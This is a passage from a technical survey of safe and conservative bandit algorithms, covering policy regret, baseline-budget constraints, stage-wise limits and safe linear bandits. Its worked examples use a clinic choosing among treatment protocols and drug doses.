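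Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, identify the cause of this anomaly. Standard regret measures how much better another action would have done in each round, assuming everyone still reacts to the learner's real history. If the surroundings react to the learner, this comparison describes a situation that could never occur. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares what the learner earned with what it would have earned by playing another sequence of actions from the start, including the reactions that sequence would have provoked. They mostly consider sequences that repeat one action.

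Cai and Zhang's clinician reacts in just this way, so she can illustrate the difference. Treat the recommendations as the learner's actions and take 1,000 patients:

| Learner | Recoveries | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends D | about 498 | about 5 | about 101 |
| Always recommends B | about 599 | about 298 | 0 |

The first learner recommends the harmful protocol to everyone and has almost no standard regret, because its clinician soon ignores it and a different recommendation in any one round would have changed very little. The failure shows up in its policy regret, since recommending B from the start would have kept her trust. The second learner has a large standard regret because, with the clinician's trust near 1, recommending C to any single patient would have helped that patient, even though recommending C to all of them would not have worked.

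*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the question of whether low policy regret implies low standard regret. For the second learner, it does not. The schedule that recommends B for the first 47% of patients and then C has a negative policy regret, about −89, because it does better than every constant recommendation.

Cai and Zhang's definition of regret avoids the anomaly differently. It compares the learner with a benchmark in which the best arm is carried out in every round, regardless of the clinician's trust. Under Assumption 1 this is nearly the same as policy regret, because a learner that always recommended the best trusted arm would lose only a logarithmic amount while the clinician's trust grew. When the assumption fails, the benchmark is 0.9, which no sequence of recommendations can reach.

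Policy regret is the more sensible measure when approval depends on conduct, but no learner can guarantee low policy regret. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment that punishes one particular first action forever. For example, a hospital might permanently shut the learner down if it gives the first patient one undisclosed protocol. A learner that picks its first protocol at random among four has a one-in-four chance of being shut down, and one that picks by a fixed rule is certain to be shut down in some hospital. Either way, the expected loss grows in proportion to H. Standard regret in this example is zero, because no action after the first round matters.

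The learner's prospects are much better if the overseer reacts only to the last m actions. Arora and colleagues' method repeats each action for a whole batch of rounds, then passes the average result to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if it were a single round. Only the first m rounds of a batch still reflect earlier behaviour. With a million rounds, the batches would be about 100 rounds long, ignoring constants. If the hospital suspended C for ten patients after each use of D, at most a tenth of each batch would be misleading. Policy regret then grows as H^(2/3), which is faster than the usual √H but still sublinear.

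The learner can find out what the overseer will tolerate if suspensions are temporary, but not if they are permanent and unannounced. Announcing the rule in advance would also solve the problem, since the learner would not have to break the rule to discover it. Cai and Zhang's clinician never forgets, so Arora and colleagues' guarantee does not cover her. Trust-aware UCB handles her because its designers built her exact rule into the algorithm.

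### Limits that change without warning

An overseer may also limit a learner's average behaviour instead of listing approved actions. In *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) mention a wireless transmitter that has to keep its average power use below a threshold without knowing in advance how much power each message will need. They ask whether a learner can respect such a limit and do as well as the best fixed policy that would have respected it in hindsight. A very small example proves that, in general, it cannot.

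In each round, the learner chooses a bold or a cautious action and only then finds out whether the round is lenient or strict. Its average penalty must not stay above zero.

| | Lenient round | Strict round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold action | reward 1, penalty −1 | reward 1, penalty +1 |
| Cautious action | reward 0, penalty −1 | reward −1, penalty −1 |

If half the rounds are strict, the best policy in hindsight is to act boldly every time. The penalties cancel out, and the average reward is 1.

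Suppose an opponent keeps the rounds strict for as long as the learner's share of bold actions is above three-quarters. If the learner never drops to that share, its average penalty stays above 0.5 and it breaks the limit. If it drops to three-quarters after 1,000 rounds, it has acted boldly in 750 of them. The opponent then makes the next 1,000 rounds lenient. Even if the learner acts boldly in all of these, it has done so in 1,750 of 2,000 rounds, so its average reward is at most 7/8. In hindsight, it could have averaged 1 without breaking the limit. The opponent can repeat this indefinitely, so the shortfall of at least 1/8 per round recurs.

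During a run of strict rounds, the learner cannot tell whether lenient rounds will follow. Its caution was unnecessary if they do, but if they don't, being less cautious would have broken the constraints. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) describes the same dilemma in terms of the set of strategies the learner considers. The set has to be large enough to contain the best permitted strategy in every round, but a set that is too large leads to big violations.

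Mannor and colleagues note that other thresholds in the same example may still allow the learner to match the best policy in hindsight. For the threshold used here, they show that if a share q of the rounds is strict, the learner can secure an average reward of 1 − q while staying within the limit, and that no higher target is attainable for every q. With half the rounds strict, that reward is 0.5 instead of 1.

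Later work avoids the impossibility by restricting the comparator further. Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Policy Optimization for CMDPs with Bandit Feedback*, study a more general setting in which actions can also change the situation the learner faces. They compare the learner with the best policy that would have satisfied the limit in every round, not only on average. Such a policy is safe to use at any time, so the learner doesn't need to guess what comes next. If some policy satisfies the limit by a large enough margin, their algorithm keeps both regret and total violation to order √H, up to logarithms.

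Fewer policies pass this test, so the comparator can be much weaker. In the example, the comparator may act boldly at most half the time, because acting boldly more often would give a positive expected penalty in a strict round. With half the rounds strict, it earns 0.25 on average, which is a quarter of what the best policy in hindsight earns and half of what Mannor and colleagues show is attainable. A designer who reports low regret against this comparator should also state the comparator's reward.

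Another option is to keep the stronger comparator and guarantee only a fraction of its reward. For bandits, *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* gives the usual fraction as ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the margin by which the safest strategy stays inside the limit in every round. With a margin of 0.25, the learner is guaranteed only a fifth of the best reward. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) also guarantees only a fraction, but its bound on violations does not require such a margin.

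If the overseer announces what is allowed before each round, the learner can obey the limit exactly. If rewards are also stable, it can compete with the best ordering of the arms. The impossibility arises when the learner finds out how strict the round was only afterwards.

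## Limits set by a baseline policy

An overseer who cannot say in advance which arms are acceptable may still know how well her present method, called the baseline policy, performs. She can then leave every arm open and limit how far the learner's results may fall below the baseline's. The learner can always meet this limit by returning to the baseline. The limit also never rules out the best arm, which by definition does at least as well as the baseline, so the cost of approval is zero. But the overseer gives up control over particular arms.

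Wu and colleagues call this problem "conservative bandits". Their manager, mentioned earlier, can lose at most 10% of current revenue at any point. Write μ₀ for the baseline's mean reward and α for the fraction the overseer is willing to lose. After every round h, the arms played so far must satisfy

r(a₁) + … + r(aₕ) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × h.

The sum uses mean rewards, so bad luck alone cannot break the limit.

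### The budget

The budget is the left side of this inequality minus the right side, and it must never fall below zero. If the clinic's baseline is A and α is 0.1, the learner has to average at least 0.45 recoveries per patient, and each patient changes the budget as follows.

| Protocol | Mean reward | Change in budget |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | +0.05 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.25 |

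Five plays of A pay for one play of D.

The learner doesn't know the means of B, C and D, so it cannot calculate its true budget. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses a pessimistic estimate instead. In each round it does the following:

1. For every arm, it computes an upper and a lower confidence bound, which are the average reward plus and minus the uncertainty bonus. The lower bound is never less than zero. For the baseline, both bounds equal μ₀, which the learner knows.
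2. It picks the arm with the highest upper bound as its candidate, as ordinary UCB would.
3. It works out what the budget would be after playing the candidate, valuing the candidate and all earlier plays at their current lower bounds.
4. If the result is zero or more, it plays the candidate. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

An untried protocol has a lower bound of zero, so trying it counts as a loss of the full 0.45. The first nine patients therefore receive A and the tenth receives a new protocol, and early on only one patient in ten gets a new one. With the bonus used earlier for 1,000 patients, C's lower bound rises above zero once about 18 patients have received it, and new protocols are then tried more often. By the same kind of rough calculation used for ordinary UCB, about 340 of the first 410 patients receive A. After that, the learner never needs the baseline again.

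### Saving first and saving as needed

A simpler way to respect the limit, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to play the baseline until the budget covers the most that exploration could lose, then switch to UCB for good. UCB's worst-case regret is of order √(KH), ignoring logarithms, where K now counts the arms other than the baseline. Each play of the baseline adds αμ₀ to the budget, so the baseline phase lasts about √(KH)/(αμ₀) rounds. The limit multiplies worst-case regret by about 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the clinic.

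Conservative UCB has regret of order

√( K H log H ) + K log H / (αμ₀),

so the price of the limit is an added term. To see why, consider the last time the algorithm returns to the baseline. Its pessimistic budget is too small at that moment, so its earlier plays of the baseline have saved less than the other arms appear to have used up. But no arm can use up much. UCB drops a bad arm after a number of plays proportional to log H, and a good arm soon starts adding to the budget. If Δ₀ is the gap between the best arm and the baseline, the other arms together use up at most an amount of order K log H / Δ₀. Each play of the baseline puts back αμ₀ and adds Δ₀ to regret, so Δ₀ cancels out and the penalty is of order K log H / (αμ₀).

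The two methods differ greatly in how many patients they keep on A:

| Patients | On A, saving first | On A, Conservative UCB |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | all 1,000 | about 340 |
| 10,000 | about 3,500 | about 460 |
| 100,000 | about 11,000 | about 570 |
| 1,000,000 | about 35,000 | about 690 |

Leaving constants and logarithms out of the middle column favours saving first. The last column comes from the same rough calculation as before. Wu and colleagues' proven bound is much looser. For 1,000 patients it allows a penalty of about 20,000 recoveries, so it is useful only for showing how the penalty grows.

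No algorithm can avoid a penalty of this kind. Wu and colleagues prove that, for some set of means, any algorithm that respects the limit has expected regret of at least about the larger of K/(51αμ₀) and √(KH)/7. Suppose every alternative is worse than the baseline by a small amount Δ, except perhaps one that is better by Δ. Finding out whether there is a better one takes at least 1/(4Δ²) plays of each alternative, for a total loss of K/(4Δ). The limit allows a total loss of αμ₀H, and the search would use up all of it if Δ were K/(4αμ₀H). A learner that respects the limit will then sometimes miss the better alternative and lose ΔH, which is K/(4αμ₀). This matches the penalty of Conservative UCB except for the logarithm.

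The lower bound assumes stable rewards. If rewards can change arbitrarily, the penalty for Wu and colleagues' method is of order K/(αμ₀)², again ignoring logarithmic factors. They leave open whether a better method exists.

### Simulations and excess caution

Wu and colleagues simulated a baseline with a mean of 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4, averaging about 4,000 runs for each data point. In one experiment, they fixed the horizon at 10,000 rounds and varied α, and Conservative UCB's regret rose as the limit became stricter. In the second, they fixed α at 0.1 and varied the horizon, and Conservative UCB eventually did almost as well as ordinary UCB. A third algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had low regret but broke the limit in early rounds, because it guarantees the limit only at the end.

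The bad arms in these simulations are only slightly worse than the baseline. With α at 0.1, playing a 0.4 arm loses 0.05, which one play of the baseline restores. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about an arm as bad as D.

Conservative UCB can also be far more cautious than the limit requires. In the clinic, treating one patient each with B, C and D adds 0.35 to the true budget, so nearly all of the 340 plays of A result from the learner's uncertainty about the budget. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) reports the same pattern in a simulation, where a version of the algorithm that could check its true budget had almost the same regret as UCB, while the real version had much more.

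They propose estimating past performance from the total reward received, minus one allowance for chance, because errors on individual arms partly cancel in a sum. They also propose that when the candidate fails the budget test, the learner should play the most promising arm that passes, and return to the baseline only if no such arm looks better than the baseline. Their regret bound is of the same order as before, so the evidence for an improvement comes from experiments.

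Garcelon and colleagues also consider an overseer who checks the budget only at fixed intervals, as a manager might do every few days. The learner can then exceed the budget between checks if it is back within it by the next one. They prove that the limit adds less regret as checks become rarer. Wu and colleagues' lower bound applies even when the overseer checks only once, at the end, so rarer checks cannot eliminate the added regret in the worst case.

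### When the baseline's reward is uncertain

A hospital that has used A for years knows A's recovery rate well. When the rate isn't known, the learner can estimate μ₀ as it goes, using a pessimistic value for its own results and an optimistic one for the baseline. Wu and colleagues show that this hardly changes the regret bound. But Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, points out that separate estimates can count the same error twice. If the learner is unsure how ill this year's patients are, its estimates for A and C may both be wrong in the same direction, so the difference between them may be much more certain than either one. Cheng's method bounds the difference directly, and in experiments the learner went back to the baseline much less often.

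The baseline can also be a policy that treats different patients differently. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016) describe each action by a list of features and assume that its mean reward is a weighted sum of those features, with unknown weights. Trying one action therefore gives information about others. Their algorithm, CLUCB, applies the same budget test. Its penalty for caution does not grow with the horizon if the overseer accepts a fixed probability of breaking the limit.

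CLUCB's test can fail when people only compare options, as when users choose the better of two chatbot answers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) shows that using the test unchanged in this setting can lead to linear regret. Comparisons reveal differences in quality but not its overall level, so a pessimistic estimate of total reward may stay low however much data the learner collects. Returning to the baseline doesn't help the learner improve its estimates either, because comparing the baseline with itself gives a random result that carries no information.

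Deb and colleagues score each option by its probability of beating the best one available. The best option scores exactly one half against itself, which gives the learner a fixed reference point. When the budget runs low, the learner shows the baseline next to an option it can learn from. This pairing stays within the limit, which counts only the better option of each pair, but the user may still see one bad answer.

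### Protecting the total or each patient

In the rough calculation for 1,000 patients, Conservative UCB gives D to about 19 people, compared with about 20 under ordinary UCB. The limit delays most of these trials but hardly reduces their number. Because the limit is cumulative, it protects the hospital's total but not any single patient.

The limit also becomes weaker as the learner succeeds. After 1,000 patients on C, the budget is 450, enough to give D to the next 1,800 patients. A sensible learner has no reason to do this, but the limit would not stop a software fault from causing it. The budget also does not account for the kidney damage D causes. The next section covers safety limits that are separate from the reward.

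Part of the problem is that the allowed loss is a fixed fraction of a growing total, so it grows too. With α at 0.1, the hospital accepts a loss of up to 5,000 recoveries over 100,000 patients. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) instead limits the expected loss against the baseline to an amount that grows only logarithmically. It also describes a 2025 result by Müller and colleagues that keeps this loss constant if the baseline chooses every action with positive probability. The clinic could use that result only if its doctors already gave D to some patients.

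A stage-wise limit applies to every round separately. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) requires each action to have an expected reward of at least 1 − α times the baseline's. It gives the example of clinical trials, where this limit prevents good results for earlier patients from justifying a poor treatment for a later one. In the clinic, the limit allows A, B and C for every patient but never allows D.

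However, the learner does not know this at the start. It learns nothing about one protocol by trying another, so it could never show that B or C was acceptable and would have to give A forever. Moradipari and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that actions vary continuously, as doses do, and that mean reward is a weighted sum of an action's features. The learner can then make random changes to the baseline action that are small enough to keep mean reward above the limit whatever the weights are, and use the results to learn about actions further away.

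In one simulation, the baseline earned 0.5 and the lower limit was 0.4. The learner's early actions had an expected reward of about 0.475, and its expected reward stayed above 0.4 as it moved to better actions. The number of times it needs these cautious actions grows only logarithmically with the horizon, but the bound on that number is proportional to 1/α⁴, so halving α raises the bound sixteenfold.

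A limit that holds in every round may still apply only to an average across learners. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) studies a network of learners that all play the same action but receive different local rewards, and its limit applies to the mean reward across the network. If a treatment cured 90% of patients in one hospital and 10% in another, the average would be 50%, which would meet a 45% minimum in every round even though the second hospital's patients did very badly.

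Sharing data speeds up learning in this model. The bound on regret falls in proportion to the square root of the number of learners, and the stage-wise limit adds only a smaller term. In the experiments, estimation error after 1,000 rounds fell from 0.0033 with one learner to 0.0011 with ten. Going from 100 learners to 1,000 reduced it by about 7%, much less than would be expected from square-root scaling.

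### Limits on the reward actually received

The limits so far apply to expected rewards and hold only with high probability. A company that has to repay a debt, however, cares about the money it actually receives. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2021) therefore requires the total reward received to stay above 1 − α times the baseline's total with certainty.

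GenCB can turn any standard bandit algorithm into a conservative one. Before each round, it checks whether the limit would still hold if the next play earned nothing. If so, it lets the standard algorithm choose, and otherwise it plays the baseline. The expected penalty does not grow with the horizon, because the standard algorithm eventually earns more than the limit requires by an amount proportional to the number of plays, while the effect of bad luck grows only with about the square root of that number. In simulations, GenCB also played the baseline less often than Conservative UCB, because it counts the rewards it has received rather than pessimistic estimates of them.

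The certainty depends on the baseline giving a known, constant reward. Du and colleagues give the example of a bank deposit, with shares as the other arms. They also allow a reward that varies within known bounds, as long as the lower bound is above zero. Protocol A does not qualify, because any one patient may fail to recover, which gives a reward of 0. If this happens with the first patient, the total is 0, below the required 0.45, and no choice of protocol could have ruled this out. The method therefore suits investors better than hospitals, although Du and colleagues also mention health care as an application.

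### The baseline policy and the own policy

The clinic's baseline policy and the clinician's own policy are both "give A", but the learner chooses when to return to the baseline, while the clinician chooses when to act on her own policy. The learner can influence the clinician's choice only through her trust.

Conservative UCB uses the baseline less and less, because its budget grows once it has found a good arm. The clinician, by contrast, may use her own policy more and more, even after the learner has found a better arm, if that arm lies outside her trust set. Conservative UCB also needs the baseline's reward, or an estimate of it, to check its budget, whereas the clinician's learner cannot observe her own policy.

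If the learner only advises and must also respect a baseline limit, recommending A adds to the budget and raises the clinician's trust. If she follows a recommendation of C, the budget rises by 0.45 but her trust falls. The learner can therefore have a large budget while the clinician ignores its advice.

### When actions change what comes next

A budget works in a bandit because each play of the baseline adds the same amount, whatever happened before. In reinforcement learning, actions also change the state (the situation the learner faces next), so the baseline may later collect less reward than if the learner had never departed from it. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as the main new difficulty.

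Suppose the clinic treats the same patients every month, and D leaves them in a condition in which A works only 30% of the time. The limit still requires 0.45 per visit, because patients who had always received A would recover 50% of the time. Returning to A now lowers the budget by 0.15 per visit, whereas it used to add 0.05. A is no longer a safe option, so the learner has to consider an action's later effects before taking it.

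Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, CUCRL2, models how actions change the state. It computes an optimistic policy and a pessimistic estimate of that policy's reward, and runs the policy only if the estimate keeps the total reward above the limit. They prove that regret still grows as √H. However, the number of rounds spent on the baseline can also be of order √H, whereas in a bandit it grows only logarithmically.

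In a simulation of monthly stock ordering for a warehouse, CUCRL2 respected the limit in every setting tested, while the unconstrained algorithm often broke it in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps. The baseline policy was already close to optimal, earning 0.565 per step against a best possible 0.603.

The proof assumes that the learner can eventually reach every state from every other, whatever policy it follows. In the clinic, patients harmed by D would always recover eventually, even if they kept receiving D. The guarantee therefore does not cover permanent harm, which a later section discusses. Garcelon and colleagues do not know whether a weaker assumption would be enough.

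The problem is easier if the learner starts afresh at regular intervals, called episodes, because damage cannot carry over from one episode to the next. The budget then works much as it does in a bandit. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) applies the limit to each episode separately, so the learner can no longer use budget built up in one episode to explore in another.

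The StepMix algorithm combines the baseline with an optimistic policy. At each step, it follows one or the other with probabilities chosen so that even a pessimistic estimate of the episode's reward meets the limit. As the learner gathers data, it can follow the optimistic policy more often. Regret is of the same order as without the limit, plus a term that depends on the baseline's quality and the permitted loss. The method also works if the learner has only records of a safe policy in use, provided there are enough of them.

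In the clinic, with one patient per episode, the same idea would let the learner give each patient an untried protocol with probability 0.1 and A otherwise. Even if the new protocol cured nobody, each patient's expected chance of recovery would be 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, exactly the limit. But one patient in ten would receive the untried protocol, and that patient's chance of recovery could be zero. Li and colleagues motivate their limit with a robot that must not suffer damage while learning to walk. A limit on expected reward can make such damage rare if the reward includes a large enough penalty for it, but cannot rule it out.

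## Safe actions the learner must identify from data

A hospital that worries about toxic side effects can limit them directly instead of limiting lost recoveries. It might require that a treatment's expected toxicity, on some agreed scale, not exceed 0.5. Unlike an approved set, this rule doesn't list the allowed treatments, and there may be nobody who knows which treatments meet it. The learner has to find out which actions are safe as well as which are good, without breaking the rule while it learns.

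Here, "cost" means the quantity the overseer limits, such as toxicity. Regret is measured against the best action that actually meets the limit, so it does not include reward lost to the approval requirement.

### A dose with an unknown limit

Suppose the clinic has to choose the dose of a single drug, between 0 and 1. The expected cost is slope × dose, and the limit is 0.5. The true slope is 0.6, so doses up to 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.833 are safe, but the learner knows only that the slope is at most 1. It can safely start with doses up to 0.5, because these would meet the limit even if the slope were 1.

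The learner measures the cost in some patients and estimates a range of plausible slopes. If the top of the range is 0.7, every dose up to 0.5/0.7 = 0.714 is safe at every plausible slope, and these doses form the certified safe set. As the range narrows, the largest dose in the set rises towards 0.833 but doesn't reach it, because the top of the range stays above 0.6.

This works because each dose provides information about the others. Unrelated arms, such as the clinic's four protocols, raise the same difficulty here as they do under a stage-wise baseline limit. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) points out that the problem has no solution when the arms are unrelated.

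### Safe-LUCB

Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, propose an algorithm called Safe-LUCB for limits that apply in every round. As in CLUCB, an action's mean reward is a weighted sum of its features. A known formula links the cost to the same unknown weights, so the learner can estimate costs from the rewards it observes and never has to measure them. The algorithm works as follows:

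1. The learner finds the actions that would be safe for any weights up to a known maximum size. These are its starting set.
2. For a fixed number of rounds, it picks actions at random from the starting set.
3. In each later round, it works out which weights are consistent with the data and certifies every action that is safe under all of them.
4. It plays the certified action with the highest plausible reward, as UCB would.

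The random phase is needed because step 4 may never collect the data needed to certify the best action. For example, suppose each patient receives one of two drugs, again at a dose between 0 and 1. The learner knows that the first drug is safe at full dose and has a benefit of 0.6. It has never tried the second drug and knows only that its benefit and cost are each at most 1 per unit of dose. It can certify only half a dose of the second drug, with a benefit of at most 0.5, so step 4 always chooses the first. If the second drug's true benefit is 0.9 per unit and its true cost is 0.4 per unit, a full dose would be safe, and the learner loses 0.3 in benefit per patient forever.

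Ordinary UCB would not get stuck like this, because it would give an untried full dose a score of 1. In one problem that Amani and colleagues simulated, regret grew much faster without the random phase.

### The regret of safety

The loss in any round splits into two parts:

r(best safe) − r(played) = [ r(best safe) − UCB(played) ] + [ UCB(played) − r(played) ]

The second part is the usual loss from learning, which shrinks as data accumulate. Under ordinary UCB, the first part is never positive as long as the confidence bounds hold, because the best arm is always available. Safe-LUCB plays the highest-scoring certified action, but the best safe action may not be certified yet, so the first part can be positive. Amani and colleagues call this part the "regret of safety".

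With the two drugs, the loss is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 per patient. For the single drug, suppose the benefit equals the dose and the learner knows this, so it has nothing to learn about rewards. When the upper end of its range for the slope is 0.7, it gives a dose of 0.714 instead of 0.833, and the loss of 0.119 is entirely regret of safety.

### Why a binding limit is harder

How long the regret of safety lasts depends on the safety gap, which is the limit minus the expected cost of the best safe action. If the benefit keeps rising with the dose, the best safe dose is 0.833. Its expected cost equals the limit of 0.5, so the gap is zero. If the benefit instead peaks at a dose of 0.6, the expected cost there is 0.36 and the gap is 0.14. Once the learner has ruled out slopes above 0.83, it can certify that dose and has no further regret of safety, although it may still have to find the peak.

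The table below shows how many patients the random phase needs before the learner can certify the best dose. The calculations assume doses spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 for each cost measurement, and a learner that allows for four standard errors. Like the earlier calculations, they set averages to their true values.

| Best safe dose | Expected cost | Safety gap | Patients needed |
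|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.14 | about 35 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.08 | about 150 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.02 | about 3,100 |
| 0.833 | 0.50 | 0 | no number is enough |

Amani and colleagues prove a similar result for their model. The required length of the random phase grows in proportion to 1/gap², but only logarithmically with the horizon. If the gap is positive and the learner knows it, total regret is of order √H, ignoring logarithms, the same as without a limit.

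If the gap is zero, their bound rises to order H^(2/3). A random phase of n rounds incurs a loss proportional to n and leaves an error of about 1/√n in the estimated slope. Every later dose then falls short by a similar amount, which adds about H/√n in total. The two losses balance when n is about H^(2/3). The same trade-off gives H^(2/3) for an ordinary bandit learner that explores for a fixed period and then commits to one arm.

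A learner that does not know the gap can assume it is zero, but it may then explore far longer than necessary. Amani and colleagues also suggest a variant that calculates a lower bound on the gap as it explores and ends the exploration phase once it is long enough for that bound. This variant did better in their simulations, but they give no separate regret analysis for it.

Hutchinson, Turan and Alizadeh (2023) explain in *Directional Optimism for Safe Linear Bandits* that when rewards are linear, the best safe action is always as far out in its direction as possible. Their model assumes linear rewards, so it excludes a reward that peaks at 0.6. A positive gap can still arise if the available actions stop short of the limit, for example because the pharmacy supplies no dose above 0.6.

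### Whether the slower rate has been improved

The H^(2/3) calculation uses only data from the random phase, but later doses also provide information about the slope. A learner could skip the random phase and always give the highest certified dose. After h patients, its error would be about 1/√h, and these errors add up to order √H. The next table compares the two calculations for a benefit equal to the dose.

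| Patients | Regret with a random phase, using only its data | Regret with the highest certified dose from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1,000 | about 140 |
| 1,000,000 | about 24,000 | about 1,300 |

Safe-LUCB would do better than the middle column because it keeps updating its estimates. But at the length that minimises the middle column, the random phase alone would lose about 350 and 8,000, respectively.

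Skipping the random phase is harder with several features, as the two drugs show, because the learner may neglect the feature that matters. Later methods solve this by making the learner more optimistic about actions it cannot yet fully certify. Pacchiano and colleagues multiply the reward bonus by

1 + 2(1 − r₀)/m,

where r₀ is the reward of an action already known to be safe and m is its margin, meaning how far its cost lies below the limit. In the two-drug example, giving no drug has a reward of 0 and a margin of 0.5, so the factor is 5. If the learner estimates the second drug's benefit at 0.5 per unit, give or take 0.5, half a dose scores 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 = 1.5. This beats the first drug's 0.6, so the learner tries the second drug and can gradually certify higher doses.

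Hutchinson and colleagues instead score each drug at the highest dose that might be safe. The second drug then scores 1, so the learner chooses it but cuts the dose to the certified half. They also show that if one direction is clearly best, the number of times the learner chooses a wrong direction grows only as a power of log H. After that, the learner only has to approach the limit in one direction, as in the single-drug example.

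In a third method, Thompson sampling, the learner draws a random guess at the reward weights each round and plays the action that would be best if the guess were right. *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information* (Moradipari, Amani and colleagues, 2019) makes the guesses vary more than usual so that uncertified directions look attractive often enough. In simulations, the learner's regret was of the same order as if it had known the true safe set.

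All three methods have regret of order √H even when the limit binds, which improves on the H^(2/3) rate for learners that can measure the cost of each action they take. Safe-LUCB receives only rewards, and in that setting the improvement is known only in special cases.

One such case is a limit on the reward itself. Suppose the benefit of a drug is the fall in blood pressure, and the hospital limits that fall to 0.5 because too large a fall is dangerous. If the highest plausible slope is 0.7, the learner gives a dose of 0.714, whose highest plausible benefit is 0.7 × 0.714 = 0.5. The best safe dose also achieves a benefit of 0.5, so the regret of safety is zero however wide the range of slopes.

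Moradipari et al. and Pacchiano et al. both say their results do not extend to the general case. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) also compares H^(2/3) for Safe-LUCB with √H for later methods that observe costs.

There is some reason to think the general case is harder, though the argument is only rough. Suppose each drug's cost per unit equals the other drug's benefit per unit. The first drug has a benefit of 0.8 and a cost of 0.6, and the second has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.8. At their highest safe doses, the first gives a total benefit of 0.667 and the second 0.375. But patients on the first drug reveal only its benefit, so the learner must give other patients the second drug to learn how much of the first is safe. Each of those patients gets at least 0.29 less benefit than they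 would from the first drug at its highest safe dose. If n patients receive the second drug, the error in the first drug's limit is about 1/√n, which leads to the H^(2/3) trade-off again. Amani and colleagues left the question of a lower bound open.

### The margin of the known safe action

A learner that must respect the limit from the first round needs at least one action it already knows is safe. The larger that action's margin below the limit, the faster the learner can explore. Pacchiano and colleagues call this margin the "safety gap", but Amani and colleagues use the same term for the margin of the best safe action. The two can differ. For example, a drug can be far below the limit at dose zero and exactly at the limit at its best safe dose.

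For d features, Pacchiano and colleagues' regret bound is of order

( 1 + (1 − r₀)/m ) × d√H,

ignoring logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of d√H and (1 − r₀)/m², up to constants. For example, if the known safe action earns 0.5 and has a margin of 0.01, every algorithm loses at least about 240 on some problem once the horizon exceeds about 220,000 rounds. If the margin is as small as 1/√H, regret can be forced to grow in proportion to H.

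These bounds do not settle whether the √H term must be divided by the margin. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) describe this as an open question in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*. Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026) say in *Replicable Constrained Bandits* that the dependence is tight, citing a 2025 result by Stradi and colleagues.

Kitamura and colleagues also show how to use a safe policy when the learner cannot treat it as one more action. Early on, the learner's cost estimates are so uncertain that it may be unable to certify any policy, including the one it has been told is safe. It therefore plays that policy until it can confirm from its own data that the policy is safe with some margin. This takes on the order of log H / m² rounds, after which the learner can also certify policies close to the safe one. The method extends to reinforcement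 learning with a limit on the expected total cost of each episode.

### Trading regret against violations

If no action is known to be safe, the learner can't guarantee that it will never break the limit, but it can try to keep the total violation small. This total is the sum of the amounts by which actions exceed the limit. Caution in other rounds doesn't reduce it, whereas caution does add to the budget under a baseline limit.

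In the single-drug example, suppose the plausible slopes run from 0.5 to 0.7. A cautious learner gives a dose of 0.714 and loses 0.119 in benefit. A learner that gives the highest dose that might be safe chooses 0.5/0.5 = 1, which has an expected cost of 0.6 and exceeds the limit by 0.1. Only a dose of 0.833 avoids both the lost benefit and the violation, and the learner does not know the slope precisely enough to find it. Its uncertainty shrinks at about 1/√h, so either the lost benefit or the violations add up to order √H.

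*Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (Gangrade, Chen and Saligrama, 2024) proves that this trade-off is unavoidable on some problems that look easy. These problems have a wide gap between the best option and the others, which normally keeps regret logarithmic. But when a safety limit is unknown, the learner cannot locate the best safe action exactly, so either its regret or its violations must be of order √H. The paper's algorithm is optimistic about both reward and safety. Its regret grows only as (log H)², while its violations grow as √H. If the overseer tolerates violations below some fixed size, the total of the larger ones also grows only as (log H)².

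*Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different kind of limit. The sum of regret and violations is at least of order √H, because a learner that is too pessimistic gives up reward and one that is too optimistic breaks the limit.

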